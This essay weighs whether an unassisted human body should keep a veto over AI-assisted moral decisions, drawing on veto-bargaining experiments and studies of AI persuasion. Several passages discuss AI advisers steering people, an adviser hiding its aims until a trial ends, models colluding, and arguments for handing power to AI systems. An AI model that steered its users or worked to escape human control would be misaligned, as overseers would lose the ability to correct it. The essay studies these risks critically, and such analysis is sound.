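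The comparison also leaves out steering, because nobody suspects Carlsen of trying to lose. If a gambler had paid him to lose certain games, a beginner with a veto could stop him from giving his queen away for nothing. But the beginner would also stop him from sacrificing his queen to win, and would miss a subtle losing move. The case for a veto over moral advisers therefore depends on how likely steering must be for the veto to do more good than harm, and on whether the veto holders can recognise the conclusions that steering produces.

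A mistaken veto by the unassisted body can also do far more damage than one in most chess positions. When the beginner rejects a move, Carlsen must play another, and his second choice is usually almost as good, whereas rejecting a proposal leaves the status quo in force.

Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, but the members of the unassisted body have interests of their own. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon knows much more about medicine. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions, and notes that nobody would ask people who know nothing about cancer which treatments to develop, but patients still choose whether to accept those treatments. The patient's right to refuse is a good reason to give people a veto over changes to their own lives, but a poor reason to give them one over the protection of digital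 minds, because the minds would suffer from a refusal.

He offers a compromise that fits this distinction. People could keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide how to use resources much farther away. A human veto limited to the solar system would cover the matters that most people care about. It would also leave any serious human error about digital minds uncorrected there, which he accepts in exchange for better decisions elsewhere.

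### The corrections people oppose most

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that the moral errors people have not yet corrected are often the ones they least want to correct, because people tend to make the changes they oppose least. An adviser that found these errors would therefore recommend changes that people strongly oppose. His example is the suffering of wild animals. Almost all sentient beings are wild animals, but most people have never thought about their suffering as a moral problem, and he expects them to ignore an AI that told them to take it seriously.

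This gives a reason to expect a veto to block an unusually large share of important reforms, and voters have certainly blocked reforms that later majorities supported. But people also oppose many recommendations because those recommendations are wrong. An adviser that reasons carefully from a false premise will also reach conclusions that most people reject, so opposition alone cannot show whether a recommendation is an important reform or a mistake.

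In a hypothetical example, an adviser makes 100 radical recommendations, and the unassisted body rejects 80 per cent of the sound ones and 95 per cent of the unsound ones. If 90 are sound, the body blocks 72 sound changes and 9 or 10 unsound ones. If only 30 are sound, it blocks 24 sound changes and 66 or 67 unsound ones. Only the adviser's reliability differs between the two cases. The selection argument therefore strengthens the case against a veto only for someone who already has reason to trust the adviser.

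Bentham's Bulldog also argues that people have little motivation to do what is right in the abstract. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely change their behaviour. But voting is easier than acting alone. An owner who would not free her digital minds while her competitors kept theirs might vote for a law that made every owner do so. An unassisted body may therefore vote more ethically than its members' private behaviour suggests, at least where they share the costs evenly.

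### Speed

The third argument is that AI will speed up events until people cannot decide quickly enough. Bentham's Bulldog expects some threats to require decisions faster than any human could make them, so a body whose consent is required for everything would be dangerously inflexible.

He is right about emergencies, but the veto need not apply before a measure takes effect. The assisted body could act at once, with its measure lapsing after, say, 90 days unless the unassisted body approves it. This would work for a temporary ban on a dangerous technology, but not for a measure with irreversible effects, such as launching probes to settle other star systems.

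Permanent moral rules rarely need to be adopted so quickly, except where rivals may act first, as in the example of proposal B. In that case, an agreement among the rivals would do more good than faster voting.

The number of decisions is a harder problem. If the members need two working days for each proposal and sit for 200 days a year, they can judge 100 proposals a year, while AI-assisted researchers might produce 10,000. A hundred parallel bodies could judge them all, but they might reach inconsistent decisions. If one body judges only the most important proposals, whoever selects them gains much of the agenda setter's power. To avoid this, the body could choose which proposals to examine or draw some at random.

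### What the case for AI control concedes

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a period in which people make high-stakes decisions in consultation with AI, rather than an immediate transfer of power. He notes that, for a time, teams of a person and a chess program could beat stronger programs playing alone.

Chess players could tell when that time had passed, because the programs began to win without human help. A trial period for moral advisers would have to produce comparable evidence. People and their advisers would need to disagree often, and people would then need to find out who had been right, perhaps by trying reversible reforms and asking those affected. An adviser that concealed its aims might also behave well until the trial ended. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this danger and, before any transfer, wants to see either good behaviour in important situations where the system could have misbehaved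 or interpretability research (the study of a system's inner workings) that reveals its motives.

He also proposes a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which people could take power back if the transfer came too early. AI decisions would then stand unless people acted, whereas under an unassisted veto nothing changes unless the body holding it consents. To correct even one bad decision, people would have to agree on a step as large as taking power back, and they would depend on AI systems to obey them.

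The process also conflicts with one of his methods of transferring power. He suggests giving digital minds political rights, after which their numbers would eventually let them make nearly all decisions. If people later removed digital minds from power, doing so would disenfranchise most of the population, which is the wrong he wants to prevent. Digital minds would need safeguards against this, and those safeguards would make the process harder for people to use.

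His remaining safeguard is a system of vetoes. To prevent one company from building its own interests into the AI that governs everyone, governments could require the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind to agree on a plan. Human and AI investigators would check that the models were not colluding. Anyone who accepts this safeguard accepts that when an adviser might have bad motives, a veto can be worth having even though it blocks some good changes. The disagreement is then about which veto players add protection.

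Suppose the three models have their ideals at 7, 8 and 9 on the line that measures protection for digital minds, and the status quo is 0. The winset then runs from 0 to 14, and the models at 7 and 9 absorb the model at 8. An unassisted body at 4 would cut the winset to the range from 0 to 8. The models would check one another only within a narrow range of opinions, and the unassisted body would add a different opinion, though it might be a worse one.

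Shared training also makes the models' errors similar. If each model approves 20 per cent of harmful plans and they err independently, all three approve fewer than 1 per cent. If half of each model's errors come from a source that misleads all three, all three approve about 10 per cent. Requiring agreement therefore protects well against a bias peculiar to one company, but poorly against one that all three companies have reason to adopt, such as denying that the models they sell access to can suffer.

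### The case for continued human control

The best case for human control holds even if people are unwise. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, lists reasons to distrust human judgement. People lack a workable moral theory, overestimate their skill at philosophy and strategy, treat morality partly as a contest for status, and fall easily for plausible arguments and charismatic leaders. Yet they have made progress over very long periods. Since nobody understands how, Dai wants to preserve the conditions in which it happened and give no one the power to end the process permanently.

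Dai's argument answers the comparison with Carlsen without assuming that people judge better than AI. We can trust a chess program because we know what winning is. If we do not know how moral progress works, we cannot check whether a new method preserves whatever made the old one succeed. One commenter on the essay suggests that moral progress comes from ideas spreading through a network of people with different blind spots, who correct one another. If people leave much of their thinking to a few AI models, those models will dominate the network, and fewer independent critics will remain. A body that works without AI would give some of those critics practice and a reason to stay competent.

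Yudkowsky gives a related reason for caution in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, although he wanted a superintelligence to act on humanity's behalf. He did not want it to argue with people about ethics or show them its reasoning. He wrote that people should develop their own philosophies, or they might one day ask the AI what they value and learn that asking the AI is the only method they have left. If moral conclusions get their authority from what people would think after reflection, the AI has less and less to consult when people stop reflecting.

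Human control also spreads power. Someone who secretly controls the AI systems that govern every institution controls all of those institutions at once. Controlling thousands of unassisted citizens, chosen by lot and replaced every few years, would be much harder. Making the AI systems virtuous does not remove this danger if their developers can still rewrite them. Bentham's Bulldog sees this as a reason to regulate who may build such systems, and he would not transfer power to systems that served a company or a state.

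However, Dai's essay does not fully support an unassisted veto. The faults on his list would affect the unassisted body as well as everyone else, and he doubts that people can safely oversee powerful AI, so he would rather delay building it. His warning against giving anyone the power to end moral progress also applies to the veto holders, because an unassisted body with a permanent veto and a fixed membership could end it.

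Toby Ord replied to Dai that he saw the Long Reflection and Dai's proposal as parts of the same thing. He understood the Long Reflection as a continuation of the untidy process of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, religion and civil society. He thought people might do better than letting this process run freely, but warned that attempts to formalize it could make it more likely to get stuck. An unassisted veto is one such attempt, but it would carry less of this risk if it applied only to permanent decisions, because most moral change would then continue through ordinary argument and experiment.

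### Would a long reflection become stagnation?

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that a long reflection would require something like a world government, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war. A government with that much control might also be able to prolong the reflection indefinitely.

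Critics also object that reasoning can go wrong when nobody tests it against experience. Hunters who misunderstood their surroundings went hungry, and firms that misjudge their customers lose money. In a world without growth or serious competition, ideas might spread because they are flattering or because dissent is risky. Wealth would also be fixed, so many people would use moral argument to claim a larger share of it. Japan largely closed itself to the outside world for more than two centuries, and critics see little sign that isolation helped it discover moral truths.

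One reply is that competition does not reward moral truth either. Slave-owning economies competed successfully for centuries. Bentham's Bulldog expects the values that survive in the long run to be those that spread most efficiently, which may be far from both today's values and the right ones. But besides rewarding winners, practical experience shows how a reform affects the people who live under it, and a society that only debated would lose that information.

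These objections apply to a society that stops growing and experimenting, but an unassisted veto does not require that. The unassisted body could let people trade, migrate, found new communities and try temporary reforms such as proposal A, and reserve its veto for permanent rules such as proposal B. Hanson's objection still applies to small changes that are irreversible in combination. None of these changes would reach the unassisted body as a permanent decision on its own, so a veto limited to permanent rules would let them through. Extending the veto to them would bring the body close to the intrusive government he fears.

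A broad veto might therefore push change elsewhere instead of stopping it. If the unassisted body refused every law on digital minds, companies would still design them and customers would still form habits around them. After thirty years, society's treatment of digital minds might have changed completely, under the direction of commercial interests and without any formal moral decision.

### The reversal test

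An unassisted body may reject a change for good reasons, or only because its members prefer what they are used to. In 2006, Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to investigate which is the case, mainly in debates about enhancing human intelligence. Under the test, someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall must consider whether lowering it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they need to explain why the present level happens to be about the best. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

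The unassisted body can face the same test. Suppose it refuses to raise the protection of digital minds from 0 to 4, and is then asked whether it would lower protection to −4 by removing the few remaining limits on owners. A body with its ideal at −1 might accept a smaller step down, such as to −1.5, so its preference is real, though possibly mistaken. A body that refuses every move in either direction has its ideal at exactly 0. If lawmakers wrote the present rules before digital minds existed, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those rules to suit the minds best.

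The body can answer the challenge by pointing to the cost of change. If any new law costs 2 units to introduce, and the members expect at most 1 unit of benefit from moving in either direction, they should refuse both moves, even if they doubt that the present law is ideal. People may also have made plans that rely on the existing rules, or the rules may have adapted to circumstances in ways that nobody has written down. Others can examine each of these claims. The claim about adaptation is much stronger for an old custom than for a rule about a new technology.

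Bostrom and Ord also offer a double reversal test for people who give such answers. Suppose a fault in new computer chips is about to make digital minds suffer more, and the unassisted body approves a safeguard that keeps their suffering at its present level. Engineers later repair the fault, and with the safeguard still in place, the minds suffer less than they did originally. If the members would not repeal the safeguard to restore the original level of suffering, they have a strong reason to think they should have approved it even without the fault. The difficulty and expense of introducing the safeguard do not easily explain their earlier refusal, since both were the same with or without the fault.

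The reversal test works less well when a refusal leaves the choice open for later. The unassisted body might reject both a permanent equal division of space and a permanent rule that gives everything to whoever arrives first, without believing that the present lack of a rule is the best arrangement. It may want to decide later, which is reasonable as long as it expects to learn something and nobody is likely to seize the resources meanwhile.

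The test also needs a quantity that can go up or down. A proposal that combines rights for digital minds with a new tax and a treaty has no obvious opposite. The test can show that objections to a change need more support, but not that the change is good. A body that admitted to status quo bias might still be right to reject a proposal if the advisers behind it had been steered.

Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument about the veto itself. He answers the objection that handing power to AI is irreversible by arguing that leaving power with people can also have irreversible results, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why starting with human control and perhaps passing power to AI would be less risky than starting with AI control and perhaps passing power back.

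One reason against repealing the veto is that people can give up power later, but they may be unable to get it back from much more capable systems, whatever the law says. Bentham's Bulldog would train AI systems to worry about lock-in, and reports that current models already express more concern about it than most people do. But what a model says when asked is weak evidence of what it would do with power. His comparison between models and people has more force against a particular human body that has no intention of giving up its veto, because the option to hand over power later is worth little if its holders will never use it.

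## Experiments: how veto holders vote, how far AI shifts moral views, how well people overrule machines

In the error models, the value of a veto depends on how often its holders block good and harmful changes, how far advisers can move people's opinions, and how well people recognise advice they should refuse. The worked examples used invented figures for all of these. Experiments have measured something close to each, though usually one at a time and on questions much simpler than the rights of digital minds.

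### Bargaining with a veto player

In many laboratory studies of vetoes, a small committee divides a sum of money. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) compared committees in which one member could block any division with committees without such a member. Committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus. Veto power also made proposers substantially stronger, and members without a veto were much more willing to compromise than the member who had one.

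Sung (2007), in *Essays on veto bargaining games*, describes committees whose money shrinks each time a proposal fails, by 50 per cent for urgent committees and 5 per cent for non-urgent ones. After two failures, an urgent committee would have a quarter of its money left and a non-urgent one about 90 per cent.

Proposal A, the ten-year protection for digital minds, resembles the urgent case because the minds may suffer while the two bodies negotiate. But in the laboratory, delay costs the veto player money too, which gives them a reason to settle. The members of an unassisted body would lose little by holding out, so they might delay agreement for longer than the laboratory committees did.

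In those experiments, each committee divided its money once, whereas a moral conclusion would stay in force until the two bodies replaced it. Nunnari (2021) studied a situation closer to this in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*. He recruited 96 students in San Diego and put them in committees of three, in which one member had a permanent veto. In each round, a committee divided 60 tokens worth two dollars. Each member wrote a proposal, the computer picked one at random, and it passed if the veto player and at least one other member voted for it. Otherwise the previous round's division applied again.

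After each round, a die roll decided whether the game continued, with a chance of three-quarters in some sessions and one-half in others. Committee members in the sessions with the higher chance had more reason to think about later rounds, so Nunnari calls them more patient.

The veto player's share rose gradually from round to round. Once it reached two-thirds of the tokens, it fell below that level in only 2 or 3 per cent of rounds. Equal or nearly equal divisions also tended to last, although Nunnari's theory predicts that a committee will abandon them at once. They survived 80 per cent of rounds in the patient committees and 55 per cent in the others, so the students kept some divisions that the veto player and another member could both have gained from changing.

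The veto player gained even when someone else made the proposal. On average, these proposals would have cut the veto player's share by less than one token, but the ones that passed raised it by about 4 tokens in the patient committees and 7 in the others, since the veto player could block the rest. When veto players' own proposals passed, they took 17 to 21 tokens from the richer of the other two members, kept about half and gave most of the remainder to the poorer one.

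Nunnari's counts of proposals and votes also imply that, in the patient committees, 64 per cent of the veto player's proposals passed, against 51 per cent of other members' proposals. In the less patient committees, the figures were 81 and 56 per cent. Every committee had a veto player, so these figures do not measure how many more proposals would have passed without one.

The gradual rise in the veto player's share suggests that an unassisted body could, over many rounds, pull policy towards its own ideal as well as block changes. This would be welcome only if that ideal was a good one. But the unassisted body cannot write proposals, and Nunnari proves that, in one class of equilibria, a veto player who can never propose keeps exactly the share it started with. The experiment did not test this, because every member had an equal chance of making the proposal.

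People also seem to value a veto for its own sake. In the experiment in *Why do People Veto?* (2000), a proposer offered a division of money and a responder could resist it. The experimenters asked responders how much money they would consider as good as playing the game with each of three strengths of veto. Proposers feared stronger vetoes, but responders cared only about whether they had one. If the members of an unassisted body felt the same way, they might resist losing their veto but accept a weaker power, such as the right to delay a change for a few years, though this is a large inference from a game about money.

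### Voting on a change that may be good or bad

Unlike players dividing money, who know what they want, the members of an unassisted body may agree that they want good changes but disagree about which changes are good. In *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) tested voting rules in this kind of situation with 864 students at the University of Bonn.

The computer chose a red jar or a blue jar with equal probability. Nine students each saw one ball from the chosen jar and then voted on the jar's colour without talking. Every member earned 100 points if the group named the right jar and 10 if it did not. Red was the status quo, so naming blue corresponds to approving a change. Naming red when the jar was blue meant rejecting a good change, and naming blue when the jar was red meant approving a harmful one.

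In the version with equal evidence, 70 per cent of the balls in each jar were the jar's own colour. In the version with one-sided evidence, the blue jar held 99 blue balls and 1 red one, and the red jar held 70 blue balls and 30 red ones. A red ball was 30 times as likely to come from the red jar as from the blue one, so a student who saw one was in the position of a committee member who has found strong evidence of steering.

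Each session lasted 50 rounds, and the table gives the percentage of wrong decisions in the last 25. Under majority with veto, a change needed more votes for than against, and any member could block it.

| Voting rule | Equal evidence | Equal evidence, theory | One-sided evidence | One-sided evidence, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.3% | 6.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 34.0% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
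| Simple majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 29.3% | 24.2% |

Majority with veto was the only rule that did well in both versions, which supports the theory that members should have both a mild "no" and a veto. With equal evidence, students who saw a red ball used the veto only 2.3 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always cast an ordinary vote against. With one-sided evidence, groups made wrong decisions 29 per cent of the time under simple majority and 13 per cent under majority with veto. The difference between majority with veto and unanimity in that version was not statistically significant.

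Under unanimity, students who saw a red ball blocked the change 47 per cent of the time, compared with the 23 per cent that theory predicts for strategic voters. Some always blocked after a red ball, and others never did. Because students blocked so often, groups approved hardly any harmful changes but rejected far too many good ones. When five of the nine balls were blue, groups made the right decision in only 4 per cent of cases, while theory predicts more than 30 per cent.

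The two jars were equally likely and nearly all the mistakes were rejections, so a 38 per cent error rate means the groups rejected about three-quarters of the good changes. These students deferred to one another much less than the theory predicts, so the unanimity rule blocked more bad changes than expected, but also more good ones.

The difference would matter a lot to a veto on moral changes. Suppose the unassisted body in the earlier invented example judges proposals as accurately as the students judged the jars with equal evidence, and that a harmful change is as bad as a good one is good. If the body uses majority with veto, and its errors fall evenly on good and harmful changes, the veto is worth having when the chance of steering exceeds about 9 per cent. Under unanimity, the chance must exceed about 83 per cent.

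Those figures overstate how well people would do in a moral debate. Each student saw an independently drawn ball and knew exactly how reliable it was, and the experimenters gave every student the same goal. The members of an unassisted body would follow much the same news, and some might reject any protection for digital minds regardless of what they heard.

The labels on the ballot affected the vote too. Bouton and colleagues tested a version of majority with veto in which the buttons read "blue", "red" and "abstain". An abstention worked as the mild "no", and a vote for red blocked the change. The rule was otherwise identical, so fully strategic voters would have behaved the same way. The experimenters suspected that the labels could change the outcome, because people who see a red ball are drawn to the button marked red, and the results strongly supported this. An unassisted body would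 be wise to use a ballot on which a plain "no" counts as one vote and the veto is a separate, named choice.

### How far AI moves political opinions

The steering examples assumed that AI advisers could raise the assisted body's approval of harmful proposals from 20 to 90 per cent. No experiment has measured that effect, but several show how much a conversation with an AI system can change people's minds.

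*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Each participant was randomly assigned a human persuader, an AI persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics.

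Among the human persuaders, the best of the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research before the contest.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
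|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had spent about eight hours practising against the AI that beat them and studying what it would have written in their place. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Across the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI average.

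The AI systems were more persuasive mainly because they wrote more. An elite debater typically took a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the experimenters limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and this number closely predicted persuasiveness across all the groups.

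For a moral adviser, this finding matters more than the size of the lead. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, because their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false. People who changed their minds after hearing many claims, some of them false, might well reject the method if they saw it written out, which would mean the AI persuader had steered them.

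The results also suggest that a society could protect itself without a second body by limiting its AI moral advisers to human length and speed. This would reduce the advisers' influence but not remove it, since the limited AI systems still persuaded people about as well as the coached debaters did. It would also lose some of the benefit of fast advice.

Changes of this size can reverse a vote. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. If 70 of the 100 members of an assisted body opposed a harmful proposal and its 30 supporters never wavered, one conversation each would produce 64 votes in favour at the AI rate and 47 to 54 at the human rates. This example overstates the effect of the conversations, because some participants would have changed their answers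 without any persuasion. It still shows that a shift of a few points in average opinion can hide a large change in the number of people on each side.

Persuasion also changed how much people donated. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system increased donations by 21 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by about 7 pence.

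### How long the effect lasts and whether people notice

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

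If the effect of a single conversation fades this much, a waiting period could do some of what a veto does. The assisted body could vote on a proposal, wait a year without consulting its advisers about it, and vote again. Proposals that passed because of one persuasive session would often fail the second vote. Voting without a wait is most dangerous when the effects are permanent. If a body adopted proposal B, the permanent division of space, on the day its members were persuaded, their later doubts would not undo it.

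Members of an assisted body, however, might consult their advisers every day for years rather than once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which is probably the most important unanswered question about steering. Small lasting effects from many conversations could add up to a large one, or people could stop responding after the first few.

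The experimenters did not tell participants whether their partner was human. They also did not ask participants what they believed, because asking might have affected later conversations. The results therefore cannot show whether people would resist an adviser they knew was an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, which suggests that a label alone would be a weak defence.

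### How far AI moves moral views

People often hold moral convictions more firmly than opinions about policy. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One reasoned from moral rules, such as the rule against harming an innocent person, and the other from consequences for overall welfare. In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they judged the same dilemmas after discussing each with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

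In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring a large benefit, so moral rules favor refusing while welfare favors acting. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both favor refusing. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets gives one score for attachment to rules and another for concern with consequences.

People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their concern with consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, so the first had shrunk by about two-fifths and the second by a quarter. Lyu and colleagues call this decay slight, but if it continued at a similar rate, the effects would be small within a few months, as in the experiments on political opinions.

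The second experiment involved 274 Americans and included a group that judged the dilemmas without any chatbot. Afterwards, everyone rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, none of which the chatbots had mentioned. People who were more attached to rules after talking to the rule-based chatbot were less willing to vote for each of the policies. The consequence-based chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by noting that people who focus on rules tend to see causing harm as worse than allowing it, and that voting for a new policy feels like an act while keeping the old one does not.

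The 11 policies included legal abortion, gun restrictions, compulsory vaccination, government surveillance and methods for interrogating terrorists. Hardly anyone would call all of these good or all bad, so the rule-based chatbot made people warier of new policies in general, which is how veto holders behave according to the freezing view. If most public AI systems argued from rules, members of an unassisted body could absorb a bias towards the status quo from the surrounding debate and then block more changes of every kind, even though nobody had mentioned the proposals to them.

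The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that moral views shifted. Lyu and colleagues inferred the effect on policies from a statistical analysis in which the chatbot changes the score and the score changes the vote. Such an analysis can mislead if something else affects both the score and the vote. The experiment also measured how people said they would vote in an imaginary case.

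*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated immoral acts, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, from 1 to 9. The participants discussed half of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their rating and half with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5 and for greater strictness if they had rated it below 5.

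The strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on average, and the lenient ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, they were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of the acts that participants had discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over those two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude only that the effect lasted.

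The result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme first answers tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation, but an experiment that sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be more convincing.

Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one and liked it about as much. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. But people can like someone whose agenda is obvious to them, so asking participants directly whether the chatbot was trying to influence them would have given better evidence. If the conclusion is right, asking members of an AI-assisted body whether they feel manipulated would reveal very little, and a log of how the adviser argued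 would be much more useful.

### Refusing advice

An adviser's influence is dangerous only if people accept its bad advice. In both studies of moral views, participants made the final judgement themselves and were free to disagree with the chatbot, but their judgements still moved towards its position.

Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied what makes people accept such advice. In their first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI systems, but advice from either shifted their judgements equally on everyday moral dilemmas. In another study, an AI system gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

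*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found the same gap between trust and behaviour among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, yet tended to shift their judgements towards the AI advice, especially when it appealed to rules. People who say they distrust AI advisers may therefore still be influenced by them.

People appear to notice when an argument makes no sense, and an unassisted body would probably reject a proposal based on such an argument. This only partly supports a veto, because a steered adviser would rarely offer absurd reasons. It would offer plausible ones that left something out, and the participants who accepted advice without any reasons would be unlikely to have checked for omissions.

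Evidence from other fields is less encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments comparing people alone, AI systems alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It did better than people alone when they were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI system alone when the AI was stronger. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, and the gains in tasks that involved creating something. Part of the reason could be that people who are worse at a task than an AI system cannot easily tell when it is wrong.

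The experiments in the meta-analysis used systems older than today's and mostly gave people problems with known answers. People working with a machine also see its advice before deciding, whereas a body with an unassisted veto sees only the proposal. That body cannot rely too much on the machine, but it also lacks the information the machine used.

Court decisions are a better test, because judges have real stakes and their own information. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly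 to striking recent events.

A body whose refusals were no better than random would block the same share of good and harmful proposals. In the error model, if good and harmful changes mattered equally, its veto would do slightly more harm than good under steering and far more without steering. A body made up of the best tenth of judges might be valuable, but finding them would require a record of who had been right.

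Courts can keep part of such a record for bail, because they learn whether the people they release return for trial, but nobody can keep one for decisions about digital minds. If only a minority of people overrule machines well and nobody can identify them, a jury drawn by lot would contain mostly people who do it badly. Majority voting would help only if their errors differed from one another.

Judges also meet the defendant and may notice what the data leave out, an advantage that unassisted members might lack. The best similar argument for a human veto is that members know things about human life that advisers do not. This is plausible when a proposal concerns families or neighbourhoods, but much less so when it concerns minds that run on computers.

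One response to these findings is to limit the status of AI-assisted conclusions. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that people should use AI summaries of a large group's views as a compass and never as binding decisions, partly because there is no single collective will for a tool to discover. An unassisted veto would be one way to enforce this, since nothing the advisers helped write would take effect on its own. But the evidence on moral advice shows that people often follow non-binding recommendations, so a conclusion's formal status does not determine its influence.

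### An experiment on the veto itself

None of these experiments gave a panel without AI advisers a veto over a panel with them after both had judged the same moral proposals. The control group in the second study by Lyu and colleagues comes closest, because it judged the same dilemmas as the people with chatbots. But its members answered individually and could not overrule anyone.

The studies also leave out the difficulty of not knowing what a good moral decision is. Students who vote on jars earn money for the right answer, and students who divide tokens know what a good result is. The persuasion experiments measured how far people's views moved without measuring whether the new views were better. Their results can therefore show how easily advisers might steer people, but not how often they would steer them towards harm.

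A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could give assisted panels advisers that argued fairly on some proposals and gave slanted briefings on others, then have unassisted panels vote on every proposal the assisted panels approved. The most useful result would be the difference in how often the unassisted panels rejected the two kinds of proposal. If the true rejection rates were 70 per cent for proposals with slanted briefings and 40 per cent for the others, as in the invented example, about 42 independent panel votes on each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 50 against 40 per cent, would take nearly 400 votes on each kind.

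Afterwards, the researchers would show members of the assisted panels the logs of how their adviser had selected its material and ask whether they accepted the method. Members who rejected it would, by their own account, have been steered. The researchers would hold a second vote some months later to see how many of the conclusions lasted after the original conversation had faded from memory.

Deciding which proposals had been harmful would be much harder, because a slanted briefing can support a good conclusion. The researchers could test only rules that a real group could adopt and later drop, such as how an online community treats newcomers. They could put some of the blocked proposals into effect along with the approved ones, let people live under them for a year, and ask which they wanted to keep. That would measure both kinds of error, but only for changes small enough to undo.

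## Statistics on governments and constitutions: do more vetoes mean less change?

Governments, unlike laboratory committees, have worked under real vetoes for decades. Political scientists have used their record to test Tsebelis's prediction that policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. The results support this prediction in some settings and contradict it in others, so the effect of a human-only veto would depend on which settings it resembled.

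### Laws and reforms in Western Europe

In *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, Tsebelis (1999) counted significant laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. He treated every party in a government as a veto player and placed the parties on a left-right scale, relying mainly on experts' ratings. He could not place the status quo on that scale, because one new safety law may change rules on accidents, sick pay and pregnancy that several earlier governments made. He therefore tested only whether divided governments pass fewer significant laws on average.

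The sample contained 75 such laws. Governments whose parties were further apart passed fewer of them, while governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors passed more. Ganghof (2003) reports in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that the most divided governments passed about one fewer law than single-party governments. He adds that the result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which lasted a very long time and so had more time to pass laws. Without those four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

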